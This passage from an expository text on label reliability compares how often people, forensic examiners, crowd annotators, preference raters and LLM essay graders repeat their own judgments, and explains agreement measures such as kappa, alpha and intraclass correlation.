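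However, the theory fitted the individual questions poorly. If guesses are independent draws, their scatter should predict how quickly the average improves. On population density, the fitted *a* was 2.77, but the scatter was 1.03. On one of the crime questions, averaging more of one's own guesses made the answer worse, and *a* was −0.47, which is impossible for a variance. Rauhut and Lorenz suggest that people may talk themselves into their first guess or make wilder and wilder ones. An *a* fitted to guesses in the order they were made therefore includes the effects of any learning or drift.

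A much larger dataset comes from a Dutch casino chain. In three yearly contests, visitors guessed how many objects were in a large transparent container, and those who came closest shared €100,000. van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analyzed the 1.2 million guesses. They split each error into a bias common to all players, a personal bias and random noise. They averaged each player's guesses in random order so that learning would not affect the comparison. The variance of the personal bias was about twice that of the noise, so averaging an unlimited number of guesses from one player would be about as accurate as averaging one guess each from 1.5 players.

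That ratio depends on the time between guesses. The correlation between a player's first two guesses was above 0.8 when they were submitted together and about 0.5 when they were several weeks apart. In van Dolder and van den Assem's fitted model, the temporary part of what two guesses share halves about every eight days. Once it has faded, the noise is 75% to 99% as large as the personal bias. Some errors therefore last for days without being permanent, and a same-day retest would count them as systematic.

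The players chose when to guess, though, and could talk to each other between guesses. People who came back after a month may have differed from those who entered several guesses at once, and a change prompted by a friend's tip would look like random error. The trend is clear in all three years, but these factors may explain part of it.

The delay before asking a labeler again should match the labeling run, as should the other conditions. An opinion that lasts a week affects the whole dataset if one person labels everything in an afternoon, but such opinions partly average out if the work takes months.

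### Face pairs judged three times

Deciding whether two photographs show the same person is a yes/no task, so the arithmetic for yes/no labels applies directly. In *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad*, Carragher and Hancock (2026) had 113 online participants judge the same 80 pairs of unfamiliar faces three times in one session. Average accuracy barely changed between rounds (81.8%, 81.0% and 80.8%), but participants were right in both of the first two rounds on only 71.2% of the pairs.

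They must therefore have been wrong both times on 100 − 81.8 − 81.0 + 71.2 = 8.4% of the pairs, or 46% of the pairs they got wrong in the first round. If errors had been equally likely for every participant and every pair, about 19% would have recurred. If each participant had made random errors at their own rate, the figure would have been at most about 23%. So certain pairs regularly misled certain people, but more than half of the first-round errors did not recur.

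Average accuracy stayed steady, but people answered "same person" more often as the session went on. Accuracy on matching pairs rose from 85.0% to 92.2%, while accuracy on non-matching pairs fell from 78.7% to 69.5%. This drift removed some errors on matching pairs and made errors on non-matching pairs more likely to be repeated, so the 46% reflects the drift as well as stable error.

Participants answered on a six-point scale that included their confidence. Averaging one person's three ratings raised accuracy to 84.0%, compared with 88.5% for averaging ratings from three different people. In a second experiment, 83 people did the task once a week for three weeks, and the figures were almost the same, at 83.9% and 88.5%. The longer gap reduced the drift but did not clearly increase the benefit of averaging.

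This differs from the casino contests, probably because of memory. A player can easily remember one guess about one container, but few people can remember their ratings of 80 pairs of strangers. With that many items, most of the variation was already present after a few minutes.

### Fingerprint examiners after seven months

The people in these experiments had little or no experience with their task, but Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested professionals in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*. An examiner compares a print of the kind found at a crime scene with one taken from a known person. The decision can be an identification (the prints come from the same finger), an exclusion (they do not) or inconclusive. The examiner can also reject the first print as unusable before comparing the two. The researchers knew which pairs matched.

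About seven months after an initial test, 72 examiners each received 25 fingerprint pairs they had already judged, without being told that the pairs were repeats. They repeated 89.1% of their correct identifications and 90.6% of their correct exclusions. Of the 73 correct decisions that changed, 64 ended without a conclusion and nine were identifications that became false exclusions.

To study errors, Ulery and colleagues deliberately sent back up to five pairs that each examiner had wrongly excluded. There were 226 of these false negatives, and the examiners decided as follows the second time:

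| Second decision | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Excluded again | 68 | 30% |
| Inconclusive | 97 | 43% |
| Print unusable | 14 | 6% |
| Correctly identified | 47 | 21% |

These examiners had wrongly excluded 8.8% of the matching pairs they compared in the initial test. If every comparison had carried the same risk, they would have repeated only about 9% of those errors. They repeated 30%, more than three times as many, so some pairs were especially likely to mislead particular examiners. But they did not repeat the other 70% of the false exclusions, so on this measure most of the error was random. With 226 errors, the 30% figure is uncertain by about 6 points either way. It is probably slightly too low, because the limit of five pairs per examiner gives less weight to examiners who made many such errors.

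However, an examiner could avoid repeating an error without correcting it. Only 21% of the errors turned into correct identifications. If failing to identify a matching pair also counts as an error, the examiners repeated 79% of their errors. The same ambiguity arises with any labeler who switches between two wrong categories. It is harder to resolve here because "inconclusive" may be the most sensible answer for a smudged print. Ulery and colleagues therefore reserve the word "error" for conclusions that contradict the known truth.

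Examiners also rated how difficult each comparison was. They repeated about 90% of their identifications and exclusions on pairs they had rated easy or medium, but only about 70% on pairs they had rated difficult, so the ratings help to find decisions that might change. The ratings did not predict which false exclusions examiners would repeat, so they are little help in finding stable errors.

The long gap made surprisingly little difference. When examiners saw the same crime-scene print twice within days during the initial test, they gave the same answer about whether it was good enough for an identification 92.2% of the time, compared with 89.7% after seven months.

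### Checks by the same examiner or another one

Ulery and colleagues estimate that another examiner would make the same false exclusion 19% of the time. That gives three rates to compare:

- 9% for false exclusions in general
- 19% for a pair that another examiner has wrongly excluded
- 30% for a pair that the same examiner has wrongly excluded

The rise from 9% to 19% reflects pairs that mislead many examiners. The rise from 19% to 30% reflects lasting differences between examiners, either in how readily they exclude or in how they read a particular pair. Ulery and colleagues attribute much of this second rise to a few examiners with high error rates, so a randomly chosen colleague is likely to make fewer false exclusions than an examiner who has already made one.

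Checking every exclusion would reduce the share of matching pairs with a confirmed false exclusion from 8.8% to 2.7% if the same examiner did the check, and to 1.7% if a different examiner did. So a second look by the same person would catch most of these errors, and a check by someone else would leave about a third fewer errors than that.

Both figures apply when whoever makes the second decision doesn't know the first. In casework, the person who checks a decision usually knows what it was, which would make agreement more likely. A contradiction between the two decisions shows only that the comparison needs review. When the original examiners looked again, they changed their answer to "inconclusive" more often than they found the match.

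### Six false identifications

A false positive, which links a print to the wrong person, is the more alarming error. The initial test had only six, made by five examiners. Four of the six wrongly matched pairs of prints went back to the examiner who had made the error, and no examiner repeated the error. Two of the second decisions were correct exclusions and two were inconclusive.

Four cases are too few to establish much. If examiners repeated half of their false identifications, there would still be a 6% chance of seeing no repeats in four cases. The one-sided 95% upper limit on the repetition rate is the *x* at which (1 − *x*)⁴ = 0.05, or about 53%. The result also does not show that false identifications are less stable than false exclusions, since a repetition rate of 30% would produce no repeats in four cases about 24% of the time.

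The evidence about a second examiner is much better. Other participants made 143 decisions on the six pairs in the initial test, and none was a false identification. The same calculation gives an upper limit of about 2% for their false identification rate. Treating the six pairs as one group is a simplification, but the contrast is still large. An independent check by a colleague should work very well for false identifications of this kind, but the value of asking the same examiner again is unknown.

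### Handwriting and firearms

In a later study, *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons* (2022), Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues hid the repeats within the test itself. Each examiner received ten sets of handwriting twice, usually with dozens of other sets in between. For each set, examiners chose one of five conclusions, ranging from "written by the known writer" to "not written by the known writer". In 620 repeats by 65 examiners, they gave the same conclusion 68% of the time and a conclusion no more than one step away 92% of the time. They switched to the opposite conclusion in only 1% of repeats.

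Many of the repeated errors occurred in comparisons between twins. Examiners firmly attributed writing to the wrong person in 8.7% of these comparisons, compared with 2.5% of other comparisons between different writers. For one pair of twins, 13 of 48 examiners made this error on their first attempt. Ten of 33 second attempts had the same error, and five of those ten came from examiners who had made it before.

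A check by a colleague would have been a poor safeguard in that case. Another 19 of the 48 examiners thought that the wrong twin had *probably* written the text, so two thirds favored the wrong twin in total. The examiners' confidence would not have revealed the error either, since they rated 19 of the 23 false attributions as easy or very easy comparisons.

*Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons* (Chumbley, Morris and colleagues, 2021) describes a larger study, in which 173 volunteer firearms examiners made 20,130 comparisons of bullets and cartridge cases. Of these, 5,700 were used to measure how consistent examiners were with their own earlier answers. *Repeatability and reproducibility of comparison decisions by firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2023) covers the retest. The scale has three grades of "inconclusive", so an examiner can change an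 answer without switching between "same gun" and "different gun".

Even a retest of this size may contain few errors to follow up. If examiners are wrong in 1% of comparisons, 5,700 repeats would include only about 57 comparisons that they got wrong the first time. The fingerprint study had 226 because the researchers selected pairs that the examiners had already got wrong.

### Whether skill makes the remaining errors more stable

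Fiechter and Kornell conclude that experts give nearly the same answer every time and should consult other people instead of asking themselves again. The rise in the stable share from 64% to 81% fits this view. But trained fingerprint examiners repeated only 30% of their false exclusions, a lower rate than the 46% of errors repeated by untrained face matchers.

The asterisk experiments are weak evidence about expertise. The trained and untrained participants were different people, and 12 practice trials are very different from years of professional work. The trained group's *a* of 0.005 also has a standard deviation of 0.004. That group's stable share could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to nearly 100%, which includes the untrained group's 64%.

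The fingerprint study had no untrained group to compare with. Its examiners could also drop an error without finding the right answer, by answering "inconclusive", whereas face matchers who changed a wrong answer could only switch to the correct one. The examiners also made fewer errors, so random error alone would give them a repetition rate of about 9%, compared with 19% for the face matchers.

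Training could plausibly raise or lower the stable share. A fixed procedure makes answers more consistent, and Carragher and Hancock suspect that professionals who follow one would gain less from answering again. Feedback can correct a misconception, which removes stable error. In the asterisk experiments, the trained group had less than a quarter of the untrained group's systematic error, and its stable share was higher only because the difference in random error was even larger. A high stable share among skilled labelers is therefore no reason to prefer less skilled ones.

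Training can also change how willing people are to give a definite conclusion. In the handwriting study, examiners with at least two years of supervised training gave one in 35% of comparisons, while less thoroughly trained examiners did so in 60%. The less trained group gave more correct definite conclusions and more false ones. Comparing how often the two groups repeat their errors would partly measure this difference in caution.

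A better test would give experts and novices the same items and answer options, then retest both groups after the same interval. It would need about 90 retested errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between repetition rates of 30% and 50% at the usual 5% significance level. If experts are wrong 5% of the time, they would have to make nearly 1,900 judgments to produce that many errors.

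## Text annotators and preference raters asked again

Many of the human labels that go into language models are judgments about text, such as whether a post is hateful or which of two chatbot answers is better. Researchers rarely ask the same person for such a judgment twice. In September 2022, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues searched the main archive of papers on language processing for *Consistency is Key* (2025), and found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers reported how well annotators agreed with their own earlier labels. They acknowledge that many of the other papers had no need to report this, but still consider the number extremely low. More than half of the 56 papers were about machine translation.

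### Four measures of test-retest reliability

Test-retest reliability is how far a labeler's second set of answers reproduces the first. Four measures are common:

| Measure | Formula | Suitable data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Percent agreement | items with the same label twice / all items | Categories |
| Cohen's kappa | (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | Categories, two askings |
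| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance | Categories, ranks, numbers or sets of labels, with any number of askings and some answers missing |
| Intraclass correlation | variance between items / (variance between items + variance within items) | Numbers |

Percent agreement is another name for repeat agreement. It is the most useful of the four measures for splitting a labeler's error, because half the disagreement rate is the variance. But it can be high even when the answers are uninformative. Someone who doesn't read the questions and randomly answers "no" 98% of the time will give the same answer twice about 96% of the time.

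Kappa corrects for this. Gwet (2008), in *Intrarater Reliability*, gives an example in which a medical student examines 100 people twice for lung abnormalities:

| | Second time: abnormal | Second time: normal | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First time: abnormal | 74 | 1 | 75 |
| First time: normal | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The student gave the same answer for 74 + 15 = 89 people. If the second answers had nothing to do with the first, but 75% and then 84% of them were still "abnormal", the two rounds would agree on 0.75 × 0.84 + 0.25 × 0.16 = 67% of people. Kappa is therefore (0.89 − 0.67) / (1 − 0.67) = 0.67. (Gwet prints 0.673 because of a slip in one digit.)

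Ten of the 11 changes went from normal to abnormal. Random scatter produces changes in both directions equally often, so it would give a split this uneven only about 1% of the time. In a real study, the split would suggest that the student had become more willing to report abnormalities. Kappa alone does not reveal this, so the table of counts is worth publishing too.

Krippendorff's alpha can give partial credit for near misses. In another of Gwet's examples, a radiologist checks 100 chest X-rays twice for a lung abnormality, answering "no", "possible", "probable" or "definite". The two answers match on 57 X-rays, and kappa is only 0.37 because it counts a change from "probable" to "definite" the same as a change from "no" to "definite". If disagreement is measured as the squared number of steps between the two answers, it averages 0.89, compared with 2.41 by chance, and the coefficient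 is 1 − 0.89/2.41 = 0.63. This is a weighted version of kappa. Alpha, which differs only in pooling the answers from both rounds to calculate chance disagreement, is also 0.63 here.

The intraclass correlation suits numerical measurements or ratings. Gwet uses the cholesterol levels of ten people, treating them as if one laboratory had measured each person twice. The variance between people is about 653 and the variance between two measurements of one person is about 18, so the coefficient is 653/(653 + 18) = 0.97. If the variance between people had been only 18, the coefficient would have been 0.50, even with an equally precise laboratory. If the laboratory had instead read every sample 20 units too high, the coefficient would have stayed at 0.97.

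Gwet also simulated how many times to rate each item when the total number of ratings is fixed, using totals from 20 to 120. The estimate was most precise with two to four ratings per item for coefficients above 0.5, and with four or five for lower coefficients. A team that can collect 120 ratings from a fairly consistent labeler should therefore have the labeler rate 60 items twice or 40 items three times, rather than 12 items ten times.

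### High agreement with a low kappa

Suppose an annotator reads 1,000 posts twice and marks 20 as threats each time, but marks only 10 of the same posts both times. The labels match on 980 posts, or 98%. Chance agreement is 0.98² + 0.02² = 96.08%, so kappa is only 0.49. The annotator is very consistent about harmless posts, but doesn't repeat the threat label on half of the posts that first received it. If the student has to learn about threats, kappa is a better guide to label quality than the 98% agreement.

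*PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a chatbot should use what it remembers about a person, shows an extreme gap between raw agreement and kappa. Two annotators checked 200 pairs of test situations. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but kappa was 0. Kappa is calculated the same way for two people, as here, as for one person asked twice.

Kappa therefore depends on the mix of items as well as on the labeler. Labeler A, which errs on 20% of askings whatever the item, has a repeat agreement of 0.68 and a variance of 0.16 regardless of the mix, but its kappa is 0.36 if half the true answers are yes and only 0.10 if 5% are. When the share of yes answers is the same in both rounds, kappa for yes/no labels is the fraction of the total variance that lies between items, much like an intraclass correlation. That fraction is small when nearly all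 items have the same true answer, because there is little variance between them.

Gwet recommends coefficients that are less sensitive to rare labels. In the G-index, for example, chance agreement is one divided by the number of categories. For the 1,000 posts, the G-index is 0.96 and Gwet's own AC1 is 0.98. The same annotator can therefore look mediocre or nearly perfect, depending on the coefficient.

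### Delay, memory and changes of mind

Fifteen of the 56 papers in Abercrombie and colleagues' review don't give enough information to work out the delay before annotators labeled the items again, and most of the others repeated the items in the same session. Two papers compared different delays. Li and colleagues tested delays of one week, two weeks and one month on a task of matching words between translations, and self-agreement fell steadily as the delay grew. Kiritchenko and Mohammad found a similar decline over delays from a few minutes to a few days.

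This decline has two possible explanations. People may forget their earlier answers, in which case the longer delay gives the more accurate figure, because remembering an answer makes a labeler look more reliable than they are. Or they may change their minds, in which case the shorter delay is more accurate, because a change of mind makes a labeler look less reliable than they are.

Researchers mix repeated items in with new ones, without announcing them, to limit the effect of memory. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two model responses were, then saw some pairs again after a substantial delay with the responses in reverse order. The study also included pairs of identical responses to catch inattentive annotators. In a preference task, reversing the order would also cause annotators who habitually choose the left-hand response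 to contradict their earlier choices.

When a text repeats phrases, its annotator labels the same phrase more than once. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes the grammatical labeling of medieval Latin documents, in which the same formulas recur. Its author gave recurring phrases the same part-of-speech labels 99.3% of the time, working weeks or months apart with no record of earlier decisions. The paper points out that this doesn't show that another expert would agree, and that set phrases are the easiest text to label consistently.

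Changes of mind are harder to control for, especially when annotators learn from the work. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people identified social influence techniques in the same texts before and after a long annotation project. Each label was a set of techniques, so the researchers measured agreement using alpha with a distance that gives partial credit when two sets overlap. Annotators' agreement with their own earlier labels averaged only 0.44 (0.51 for experts and 0.39 for non-experts). The researchers note that perfect self-agreement would have ruled out any improvement. But if people had mostly been learning the same correct scheme, they should also have agreed more with each other afterward, and agreement between annotators rose only from 0.319 to 0.327. Shared learning therefore probably explains little of the inconsistency.

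In another project, the differences between rounds seem to have come mainly from a change the annotators shared. Annotators for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) scored how subjective texts were, and two of them later scored 250 texts again. Their new scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, which was higher than the correlation between either person's old and new scores. If each person's scores only varied randomly around a fixed opinion, two people's scores should correlate no better than one person's two rounds, because the same random variation would affect both comparisons and the two people could also differ in opinion. The two annotators must have changed in a similar way, perhaps by coming to use the scale alike.

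When Shvets compared an expert's repeated readings of Sumerian myths, the labels followed much the same sequence each time but began one segment earlier or later. A segment-by-segment comparison counts each shift as a disagreement, although the expert's interpretation of the story may hardly have changed.

Asking three times helps separate lasting changes of mind from random variation. If yes/no answers vary only at random, their order makes no difference, so "yes, no, yes" is as common as "yes, yes, no". If people change their minds and keep the new view, "yes, yes, no" is more common.

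For ratings, one can use the correlations between rounds. Suppose rounds 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.6, as do rounds 2 and 3, while rounds 1 and 3 have a correlation of 0.45. With pure scatter, all three would be equal. If the scatter is equally large in each round and each change of opinion is independent of the one before, then:

reliability = (0.6 × 0.6) / 0.45 = 0.8

In any one round, 20% of the variance is scatter. The first two rounds alone would have given an estimate of 40%. The method requires delays long enough for people to forget their answers. Someone who remembers only the latest round will repeat those answers, which makes neighboring rounds more alike than distant ones, just as a lasting change would.

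### Crowdworkers after two weeks

Abercrombie and colleagues also ran their own retest, in which they gave US crowdworkers 50 short texts for each of four tasks and invited them back two weeks later. Sixteen people completed everything. The tasks were to judge whether a text was offensive, whether its sentiment was positive, negative or neither, whether one sentence followed from another (entailment), and whether an expression such as "it" referred to anything (anaphora).

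| Task | Same person twice | Two different people | Ratio of disagreements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offensive language | 74.4% | 68.3% | 0.81 |
| Sentiment | 69.2% | 63.6% | 0.85 |
| Entailment | 72.6% | 58.6% | 0.66 |
| Anaphora | 80.5% | 76.2% | 0.82 |
| All | 74.2% | 66.7% | 0.77 |

The last column divides one person's disagreement with themself by the disagreement between two people. Two people disagree partly because each wavers and partly because their usual answers differ. Overall, wavering could account for 77% (0.258/0.333) of their disagreement. Dataset builders who interpret every disagreement as a difference in perspective would be mostly wrong about these texts. The 77% overstates wavering if people really changed their minds, and understates it if they remembered their earlier answers.

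Every participant's self-agreement was between 67.5% and 81.5%, so the inconsistency didn't come from a few careless people. But Abercrombie and colleagues had chosen texts on which earlier annotators often disagreed, so self-agreement on ordinary texts is probably higher. They also report an average kappa of 0.23. The average seems to be over texts rather than people, which may partly explain why it is low, because kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is high when most people give a text the same label.

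They had hoped to use the two kinds of agreement to tell subjective texts from ambiguous ones. A text would be subjective if people disagreed with each other but not with themselves, and ambiguous if they also disagreed with themselves. To test this, two researchers read and classified the texts, and their classifications had no significant relationship to the agreement figures. This is weak evidence against the idea, because the two researchers hardly agreed with each other (their kappas ranged from 0.02 to 0.47).

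An earlier experiment found almost the same level of self-agreement for hate speech. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) asked native German speakers who were fluent in English to label 96 texts, half in each language, as hateful or not. The participants labeled the texts again two to eight weeks later, when half of the texts appeared in the other language. The 22 people who passed all the attention checks gave the same label 74.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.49. The annotator who marked 20 threats among 1,000 posts had the same kappa but agreed with themself 98% of the time.

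Self-agreement was slightly higher across languages (76.9%) than within one (72.3%), but with so few texts, this is not evidence that switching languages helps. The researchers had expected people to be less consistent when the language changed, because other studies suggest that swearing and moral dilemmas have less emotional force in a second language. Self-agreement did not fall further between two and eight weeks, though there were few data points.

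One annotator repeated only 20% of their labels. Someone who guesses on a yes/no task should still repeat about half, so this person must have reversed the meaning of the labels in one of the rounds. That may have been easy to do, because the researchers shuffled the order of the two options. Without this person, average self-agreement would be 77%. The majority label of all 22 annotators was more stable, but it still changed for 11.6% of the texts.

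### Two standards of error in VariErr

Whether a label counts as an error depends on what one compares it with, and for one dataset the choice of standard changes where the errors seem to come from. In VariErr, where four annotators returned after two months to review the pooled labels and explanations, errors varied mostly between items when Chew and colleagues took the consensus as the truth. They also tried a second standard, which counts a label as an error if the annotator later rejected their own explanation for it. The standard deviations, on the log-odds scale, were:

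| What counts as an error | Between items | Between annotators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A label that differs from the consensus | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| A label whose explanation the annotator later rejected | 0.05 | 1.19 |

Whether ambiguous items had more errors also depended on the standard. Their odds of an error were about nine times those of other items by the consensus standard, but a third lower by the annotators' own standard. Part of the ninefold increase follows from the definition of ambiguity, because Chew and colleagues called an item ambiguous if annotators had accepted more than one label for it, and only one of those labels can match the consensus.

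Chew and colleagues conclude that individual standards describe this task better than a single shared truth. But the annotators may simply have differed in how willing they were to reject an explanation. The paper's third analysis, of how annotators judged everyone's explanations, supports this second reading because the standard deviation was 1.08 between the people judging but only 0.13 between the people whose labels they judged. With four annotators, one very strict or very lenient judge could account for much of the variation between judges.

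None of this measures test-retest reliability. The two "trials" in the consensus model are two ways of scoring a single label, one of which takes into account the annotator's later verdict on the explanation.

### Preferences after three days

Preference judgments are important because developers use them to train reward models, which then grade a chatbot's answers during its training. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), published in October, people compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. One answer drew on personal information about them and the other did not. Ten participants came back three days later and judged some of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices:

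| First judgment | Same answer preferred again | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Participants could also say that the answers were about the same, so a changed judgment was not necessarily a reversal. Strong preferences are plausibly more stable, but the 15-point difference has a margin of error of about 22 points either way, and more if some of the ten people were much less consistent than others. The researchers still tested their reward model only on strong preferences, which it predicted with 72.8% accuracy.

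That is close to the 73.9% of strong preferences that people repeated, but the model may still have room to improve. Suppose a person picks their usual favorite 85% of the time on every pair. Their two choices will then match on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of pairs, while a model that always predicts the usual favorite will be right 85% of the time. If the person instead chooses at random on about half the pairs and always makes the same choice on the rest, their choices will match about as often, but no model can be right more than about 75% of the time. Ignoring ties, a repeat agreement of 74% is therefore compatible with an accuracy limit anywhere from 74% to 85%.

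### Conflicting scores for similar prompts

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the ratings used to train chatbots may not reflect real preferences. In two public datasets, they looked for pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They found that 20% of 683 pairs were inconsistent in PRISM, where people rate chatbot responses, and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is.

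The 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs have similar prompts, but in about half of them the chatbot's responses differed, so different scores may have been justified. Only 44 pairs had the same prompt, response and model. Among these, one person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. But Ghafouri and colleagues selected these pairs because the scores conflicted, and they don't report how many exact repeats received similar scores, so readers can't calculate how often raters agreed with themselves. In an appendix that uses a much larger pool of similar PRISM pairs, the inconsistency rate is 55% instead of 20%, so it is hard to say how common the problem is.

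The PluriHarms result measures the effect of wording, using seven pairs of prompts, three of which Ghafouri and colleagues consider equivalent. On those three, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points between wordings. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0. But the average ratings for the two wordings also differed, at 80 and 65. So part of the inconsistency is a shift that many people shared, and it would probably recur if they saw the same two wordings again.

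Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the most inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. For this analysis, they measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied across *different* prompts on the same theme. Someone who distinguishes mild requests from severe ones will vary more than someone who rates everything near 100. They adjusted for how each person uses the scale, which should help, but the result is still weak evidence of whether people would repeat their ratings.

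### Error without an agreed truth

Questions about offensiveness or preference may have no true answer to compare labels with. Repeat labels can still measure random variation, but systematic error is undefined until someone chooses a standard. In an example from Chew and colleagues, one annotator marks "You're being ridiculous" as offensive both times and another marks it as not offensive both times, so neither shows any random variation. At least one of them is making a systematic error if the standard is a majority vote or a written content policy, but neither is if the standard is each person's own view.

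The choice of standard can make a large difference. In Abercrombie and colleagues' hate-speech experiment, the majority of annotators agreed with the dataset's original labels on only 71.7% of the texts. Switching between the majority's labels and the original ones would change the correct answer for the other 28%, so answers that an annotator consistently got right could be counted as consistent errors.

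Instability does limit how accurate the labels can be under any standard that assigns each text one correct label. The annotators in that experiment repeated their own labels 74.5% of the time. If their views didn't change between rounds, they were right at most 85% of the time on average, by the same arithmetic as for the reward model, so at least 15% of their labels were wrong. The actual error rate depends on the standard and may be higher.

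A standard can also be too vague to determine which labels are correct. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both may repeat their ratings almost perfectly. If the developer meant informative, the second annotator is making systematic errors that no retest will detect. If the developer never chose a meaning, there is no correct answer yet for anchor labels to record.

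## Language models as graders, sampled repeatedly

Asking a language model the same question again costs a fraction of a cent and avoids the time and expense of asking a person again. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) audited 12 language models as essay graders, collecting at least three scores per essay from each. The audit took about 110,000 calls and cost about $460.

Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting any data. Of the 2,377 essays, 977 are Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national high-school exam. Graders score these on five skills, each from 0 to 200 in steps of 40, for a total out of 1,000. The human scores come from the websites where students submitted the essays, and each essay has only one set. The other 1,400 are English essays on four tasks, and two trained people independently scored each essay.

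The graders were models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen. They returned scores without reasoning, at a sampling temperature of 0.7. Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable partway through, so only 11 models graded the English essays.

### Variation between essays, graders and repeats

All 12 graders scored every Portuguese essay three times, which makes it possible to divide the variance of the total scores by source:

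| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Essay topics | 836 | 3.5% |
| Essays on the same topic | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Graders' average strictness | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Graders' strictness on particular topics | 245 | 1.0% |
| Graders' views of particular essays | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Repeats by one grader on one essay | 1,877 | 7.8% |

The last row comes from the variation among a grader's three scores for the same essay. Its square root is 43 points, or about one step on one of the five skills. The strictness row comes from differences between the graders' overall averages. If one grader is 50 points stricter than another on one essay and 20 points more lenient on the next, and variation between repeats can't explain the change, the difference counts as a view of a particular essay.

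The variances in the three rows for lasting differences between graders add up to 7,764, about four times the variance between repeats. So two graders disagree mostly because their standards differ, and only a little because each one's grades vary from repeat to repeat.

Because this calculation does not use the human scores, it cannot reveal errors that all 12 graders share.

### Dependability after *k* repeats

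Dependability measures how reproducible one grader's score is when it is the average of *k* repeats:

dependability = essay variance / (essay variance + repeat variance / *k*)

With a single call, dependability is the intraclass correlation of one grader's scores. For a grader with the average repeat variance, it is 13,716 / (13,716 + 1,877) = 0.88. With three calls, the repeat variance falls to 626 and dependability rises to 0.96.

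Some graders had about six times as much repeat variance as others. Even so, nine of the 12 reached a dependability of 0.80 with one call, and the other three needed two calls.

The formula leaves out differences between graders because it covers only whether the *same* grader would give the same score again. If a different grader from the panel might do the grading next time, the 7,764 counts as error too. With a single grader, dependability is then 0.59 for one call, 0.62 for three, and only 0.64 for unlimited calls. One call to each of the 12 graders raises it to 0.94, because averaging also reduces the error from differences between them. But the panel's average score would still be 88 points below the human average, and more calls to the same models would not remove that error.

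### Up to 219 points apart

Sunkavalli defines a grader's severity as the gap between its average score and the human average. On average, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored the Portuguese essays 30 points higher than people did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower. The two models differ by 219 points, or 44 on each skill, which is more than a full step.

Yet the graders' correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Subtracting 200 points from every score does not change a correlation, so a school that chose its grader by correlation could not tell that one of these models would fail far more students than another.

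In English, the average scores of the strictest and most lenient graders differed by 15% to 33% of the score range, depending on the task. The two trained people's averages differed by 1% or less. A wider spread is expected with 11 graders than with two people, but the standard deviation of the graders' averages was still 8 to 15 times as large. All 11 graders were also stricter than the people on all four tasks, so a vote among them would not have corrected their strictness.

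### Steadier scores with the same errors

One pre-registered test compared the best grader on each English task with the two trained people. The figures are root-mean-square errors, in points on each task's own scale:

| English task | Best grader's error | Difference between two trained people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set 1 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Set 2 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Set 7 | 3.54 | 1.88 |
| Set 8 | 2.63 | 2.74 |

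The best of the 11 graders for each task did better than the human benchmark on only one task, even though picking the best one each time favors the models.

The Portuguese results show why more repeats would hardly help. Averaged over three calls, Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores had a root-mean-square error of 243 points, or about 59,000 when squared. Its severity, a bias of 189 points, accounts for 60% of the squared error. If its repeat variance was average, the scatter left after three calls accounts for 1%, and disagreement with the human scores about particular essays accounts for the remaining 39%. On the same assumption, a single call would have had an error of about 246 points, so the two extra calls reduced the error by about 3 points.

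Llama 4 Maverick was much closer to the human average, 40 points below it, and had an error of 165 points. Severity explains 6% of its squared error and scatter 2%, so nearly all of the squared error comes from disagreement about particular essays.

The stable share of a single score's squared error is therefore about 97% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93% for Llama 4 Maverick, higher than in any of the experiments where people guessed numbers twice. These figures are somewhat too high as measures of the graders' own faults, because any mistake in an essay's one fixed human score counts as a stable error by the grader.

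Averaging can still improve accuracy when scatter is a larger part of the error. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, a 2025 comparison of grading methods, the average of five sampled scores correlated better with human scores than a single score at temperature zero did. An average of 3.6 also carries more information than a single score of 4, because it shows that the grader's scores varied.

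### What anchor essays corrected

In a follow-up that was not pre-registered, Sunkavalli tested how far a few human-scored essays could correct the graders. The simplest method takes a grader's average error on these anchor essays and subtracts it from all its other scores. Averaged over the panel, the root-mean-square errors on other essays were:

| Correction | Error |
| --- | --- |
| None | 191 |
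| Average error on 10 anchors | 167 |
| Average error on 30 anchors | 162 |
| Average error on 100 anchors | 160 |
| Straight line fitted to 100 anchors | 154 |

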